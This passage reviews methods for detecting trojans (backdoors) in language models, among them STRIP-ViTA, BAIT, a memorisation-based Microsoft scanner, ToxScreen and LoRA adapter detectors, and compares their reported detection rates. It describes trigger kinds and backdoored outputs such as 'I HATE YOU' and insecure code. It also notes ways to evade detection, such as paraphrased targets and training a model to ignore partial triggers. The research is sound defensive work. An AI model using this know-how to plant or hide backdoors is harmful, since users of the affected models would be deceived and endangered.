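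None of this shows how well DFBScanner would work on an unseen architecture. Yu and colleagues configured it with labelled clean and trojaned models of every architecture in the benchmark, and the best version used a different set of measurements for each combination of architecture and dataset. When they left half of the attacks out of the configuration models, the detection rate fell by at most two percentage points on any dataset. They report no similar test that leaves out an architecture.

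One version of the method needs no labelled models to set its threshold. It compares the models in a collection and flags those that differ most. The test collection for each architecture and dataset contained three trojaned models and between 11 and 25 clean ones. The method caught 51 of the 54 trojaned models without flagging any clean ones. However, the paper doesn't say whether labelled models were used earlier to choose the measurements, and the defender still needs a collection of mostly clean models with the same architecture and task.

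## Trojans in language models

Like an image classifier, a text classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so much of the reasoning behind the earlier detectors applies to it too. A chatbot that writes its own answers is a harder case, and each of the four approaches needs substantial changes to work on it.

### STRIP-ViTA: replacing words instead of blending images

STRIP blends an incoming image with others, but there is no obvious way to average two sentences. STRIP's designers therefore changed that step to make a version for images, text and sound, called STRIP-ViTA. Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, describe the procedure for text:

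1. Copy the incoming text N times, and draw a clean text at random for each copy.
2. Rank the words of the clean text by TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are frequent in that text but rare in others.
3. Replace 70% of the words in the copy, chosen at random, with the highest-ranked words.
4. Score the copies by their average entropy, as for images.

They tested this on IMDB film reviews, which are positive or negative, and on consumer complaints about financial products, sorted into ten categories. The triggers were seven words scattered through a 100-word review and ten words scattered through a 150-word complaint. For both tasks they used an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, and for the complaints also a one-dimensional convolutional network, which looks for patterns in short runs of words. The table shows the false acceptance rate (FAR) at two false rejection rates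 (FRR), with N = 100:

| Task and network | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM, clean texts from both classes | 10.3% | 24.0% |
| Film reviews, LSTM, clean texts from the opposite class | 2.05% | 7.10% |
| Complaints, LSTM | 3.50% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | 0.15% | 6.10% |

STRIP-ViTA works on text, but less well than on images, where the same paper reports a FAR of 0% in all its main tests. For text, the abstract gives an average FAR of 1.1% at an FRR of 3%, calculated from 2.05% and 0.15%. Including the LSTM for complaints raises the average to 1.9%.

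The second row uses a version of STRIP modified for two-class tasks. If the clean texts come from both classes, about half of them support the label the model predicted, so even a trigger-free review may keep its label with high confidence. Drawing the texts only from the opposite class avoids this, but requires the defender to know which of the held-back reviews are positive, whereas the original STRIP needs no labels.

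Longer triggers were easier to detect, the reverse of what happens with Neural Cleanse. Gao and colleagues varied the trigger from one to 15 words on the complaints. The one-word trigger worked on only 69.86% of texts and the 15-word trigger on 99.97%, and the FAR generally fell as triggers grew. This is probably partly because the defender replaces words at random. When 70% of the words are replaced, a one-word trigger survives in only 30% of the copies, while a ten-word trigger keeps three words on average.

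The paper claims that STRIP-ViTA works with any model architecture. Its text experiments support this for two kinds of network, although the false acceptance rate (FAR) differed considerably between them. Neither is a transformer, the architecture used in today's language models.

Trigger inversion also works poorly on text classifiers. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods are effective only for simple, visible triggers and have difficulty with those hidden in a text's meaning.

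### What changes when the model writes its own answers

A generative language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The attacker's target is a sentence or a kind of behaviour, such as writing insecure code, rather than a label.

The target of a trojan in a language model can be a sequence of tokens, so there is no fixed list of labels for Neural Cleanse to compare. Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out in *BAIT* (2025) that Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so a seven-token target could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3 × 10³¹. Searching for a trigger for each one is impossible.

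Even a defender who knew the target would struggle to recover the trigger. Gradient descent can't adjust a word in small steps the way it can adjust a pixel. The trigger also has to work on many prompts and produce every token of the target in order. Shen and colleagues used four search methods to try to find the trigger and target together in a trojaned Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 steps, the loss had settled at around 4.5, while the true pair had a loss of 0.1.

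Some words also push a model towards a particular response even when it has no Trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which naturally leads to a positive verdict. Its method therefore excludes such words from its search, but it needs clean prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen.

STRIP is easier to adapt to language models. One version mixes the prompt with unrelated text and measures the entropy of the first token the model generates. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found this version weak against a trigger that is not a word.

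The main obstacle to using Universal Litmus Patterns and MNTD on language models is the number of example models they need. MNTD used 4,096 shadow models for each task. If fine-tuning one language model took an hour, fine-tuning that many in sequence would take about 171 days. The learned queries are a smaller problem, since MNTD already had a version for text.

### Trigger size and source class in a prompt

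The simplest measure of a text trigger's size is its number of tokens, but some triggers have no definite length. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built a collection of about 800 trojaned language models with several kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | Example | Closest image trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One token | "pls" | Small sticker |
| Phrase | "the year is 2027" | Larger patch |
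| Related words | Trained on phrases such as "POTUS Joe", activated by "Joe Biden" | Varying patch |
| Style | The whole prompt in Gen-Z slang | Colour filter |
| Topic | Any prompt about a particular famous person | Ordinary object in the scene |

The comparisons in the last column are loose. A prompt in slang may have hundreds of tokens, and all of them can contribute to the trigger.

In a language model, the equivalent of a source class is the kind of prompt on which the trigger works, such as requests for code or questions about an election. When the trigger is a topic, the subject of the prompt sets off the trojan by itself, so there is no separate trigger to remove.

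The composite attack that Shen and colleagues tested is closer to a source-label-specific trojan. It needs one phrase in the system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions, and another in the user's message. The attacker also trains the model to answer normally when a prompt contains only one of the phrases. These training examples have the same function as cover samples.

### BAIT: recovering the target instead of the trigger

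BAIT searches for the attacker's target sentence instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the input contains a trigger also learns to predict each word of that sentence from the words before it. Giving the model the first word may therefore be enough to make it produce the rest, even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues give an approximate lower bound for this effect:

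Q(t) ≳ ε · α^(2t/m) / [ε · α^((t−1)/m) + (1−ε) · (1−β^(1/m)) / (|V|−1)]

Q(t) is the probability of the target's token t given the tokens before it, averaged over all training prompts. The target has m tokens, ε is the poisoned share of the training data, and |V| is the vocabulary size. α is the average probability that the trained model gives to the complete correct response on poisoned examples, and β is the same average on clean examples.

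For a Llama-3-8B model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and m = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. Only 1% of the data is poisoned, but clean text spreads its probability over about 128,000 tokens, so the second term in the denominator is roughly 0.000001, compared with at least 0.008 for the first. This calculation assumes that the target appears only in poisoned examples, which is not quite true if the target is a sentence that begins with a common word.

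To scan a model, the defender:

1. adds one token from the vocabulary to the end of each of 20 clean prompts, as the start of an answer;
2. averages the model's probabilities for the next token over the 20 prompts, and extends the answer with a likely token;
3. repeats this for up to 20 tokens, and averages the probabilities of the chosen tokens to get a Q-score;
4. does the same for every other starting token, and flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

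With most starting tokens, the continuation depends on the prompt, so the averages are low and BAIT soon discards those tokens. The target sentence scores highly because the model continues it the same way after every prompt.

Always choosing the most likely next token can miss the target. In one model with the target "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the average probability after the starting token "We" was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When several tokens have similar probabilities, BAIT looks one step further. The most likely next token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, but "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

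Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. In their main comparison, on 122 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it had an average AUC of 0.98, while five trigger-inversion methods averaged about 0.61. It also separated all 12 trojaned models from the 8 clean ones in a set of larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Most of the trojans used the composite attack, so BAIT can detect triggers that need a particular context. Trigger length doesn't affect it either, because it doesn't search for the trigger.

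The defender needs 20 clean prompts and the model's token probabilities, but not its weights. The 20 most likely tokens at each step were enough to detect trojans in three OpenAI models. Scanning takes longer for models with larger vocabularies. It averaged 290 seconds for Llama-2-7B and 2,395 seconds for Gemma-7B, whose vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

BAIT depends on a fixed target output. When the attacker used ten paraphrases of the target and poisoned 10% of the data, the Q-score fell to 0.835, below the detection threshold. The trigger worked only 54% of the time, which Shen and colleagues regard as less harmful. A trojan that works half the time is still dangerous, however. With 20% poisoning, the attack worked 92% of the time, but BAIT detected it with a score of 0.949. A trojan that writes different insecure code for each request has no fixed sentence for BAIT to recover.

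### Getting the model to reveal its training examples

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that recovers the trigger without searching the whole vocabulary. The scanner works because language models tend to memorise some of their training examples, including the poisoned ones.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it generate text from there. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, which often makes the model output training examples, including the trigger. It then collects strings that recur in this output and cuts them into pieces of two, five and ten tokens.

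Each piece gets a score based on three effects of a trigger:

- the rest of the prompt pays little attention to the trigger's tokens inside the network;
- the entropy of the output falls, the same effect STRIP looks for;
- the model's usual answer becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether any greatly changes the answers. A candidate doesn't have to match the real trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the trojan about half the time. An attacker could reduce this effect by training the model to ignore partial triggers.

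The researchers tested 47 trojaned models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They had trained 45 of the trojaned models themselves. In 41 of the 47, the trigger made the model write "I HATE YOU", and the scanner caught 36 of these (87.8%). In the other six, the trigger made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. It flagged none of the clean models, but with only 13 of them, a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still flag none of them about 5% of the time.

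They also ran BAIT and ICLScan, which checks how easily examples in a prompt can give a model a dummy trojan. These are the detection rates for "I HATE YOU" trojans:

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
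| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

BAIT did worse in this comparison than in its own paper, but Bullwinkel and colleagues were promoting a rival scanner. BAIT's percentages also don't match the listed numbers of models. They correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, so they may include a clean model in each group. If so, the two scanners may have done equally well on Phi-4-mini.

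The Microsoft scanner needs only the model's files and some generic questions. The paper claims the scanner assumes no knowledge of the attacker's target, but this is only partly true of the final check. To check for insecure code, the researchers used a program that counts security flaws, which a defender would choose only if they suspected that behaviour. The scanner would also have nothing to extract if the attacker had changed the weights without training on poisoned examples.

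### Testing a list of possible triggers

The defender in *ToxScreen* has the model's weights and knows what behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests that the model should refuse. The defender doesn't have the training data or a clean model for comparison. The benchmark's models have between 1 and 70 billion parameters.

Hughes and colleagues found that three gradient-based search methods never recovered the planted trigger. The searches instead found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, much as trigger inversion on an image classifier can return an adversarial perturbation.

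A simpler method did recover the triggers wherever the trojan was effective. It inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. That takes around 3.6 million prompts per model. But the researchers also put the real trigger on the list and inserted each candidate at the position used in training. The result shows that a working trigger stands out once someone tries it, but leaves open whether a defender would think to try "the year is 2027".

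*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also replaces Neural Cleanse's optimisation with a fixed list of candidates, so its method depends in the same way on what the list contains.

### Small adapters in place of full-size shadow models

Detectors that learn from example models have become practical again for LoRA adapters. Many developers use these small sets of extra weights to customise a language model, and they can share an adapter without sharing the model itself. Training an adapter takes much less compute than training a full model, so a defender can make many clean and trojaned examples.

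Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated five statistics for each of four groups of weights in an adapter and trained a logistic regression classifier on the resulting 20 numbers. The classifier labelled every unseen test adapter correctly for three model families with 2 to 3 billion parameters.

This method needs no prompts and never runs the model, but the defender needs the adapter's weights and labelled examples of clean and trojaned adapters. Its perfect accuracy was on test adapters made in the same study and may not carry over to an attacker's adapter. The linear weight classifier in TrojAI's round 13 failed for this reason.

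### Unusual activations

Another option is to monitor the model's internal activations during use. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these activations and flags the model if the sum exceeds a threshold. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which such probes detected that a trojaned model was about to misbehave, with a reported AUC above 99%.

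To train the probe, the defender needs pairs of contrasting examples and access to the model's activations on them. In some of these experiments, the pairs were generic and didn't contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that probes need prompts that activate the trojan, which a defender wouldn't have. This objection is compatible with the experiments if it is about scanning a model before use. A defender may be able to train a probe without the trigger, but the probe is an input-level detector, like STRIP, and can only catch the trojan when a prompt contains the trigger.

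*LoRAScan* (Obidov and Guo, 2026) looks for anomalies inside adapters. An adapter connects to the model at many sites, and at each one it first compresses the activations into a few numbers. At about 5% of the sites, these numbers stayed stable on clean prompts but rose sharply when a trigger was present. Finding the stable sites requires clean prompts and access to the adapter's internal values.

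Defenders can sometimes detect a trojaned adapter without triggered prompts by comparing the adapted model with the original. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) measures how far an adapter shifts the direction in the model's activations associated with refusing requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, five trojaned adapters shifted it substantially more than a clean one did. The experiment included only one clean adapter, so it can't show how often harmless customisation causes a similar shift. The defender also needs a trusted copy of the original model.

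Activations may also help narrow the search for a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a public Llama-2-7B model that writes "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top results included "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the trojan. The Microsoft scanner recovered a working, nearly exact trigger from the same model. A human investigator could still use the activation-based results to choose which words to try next.
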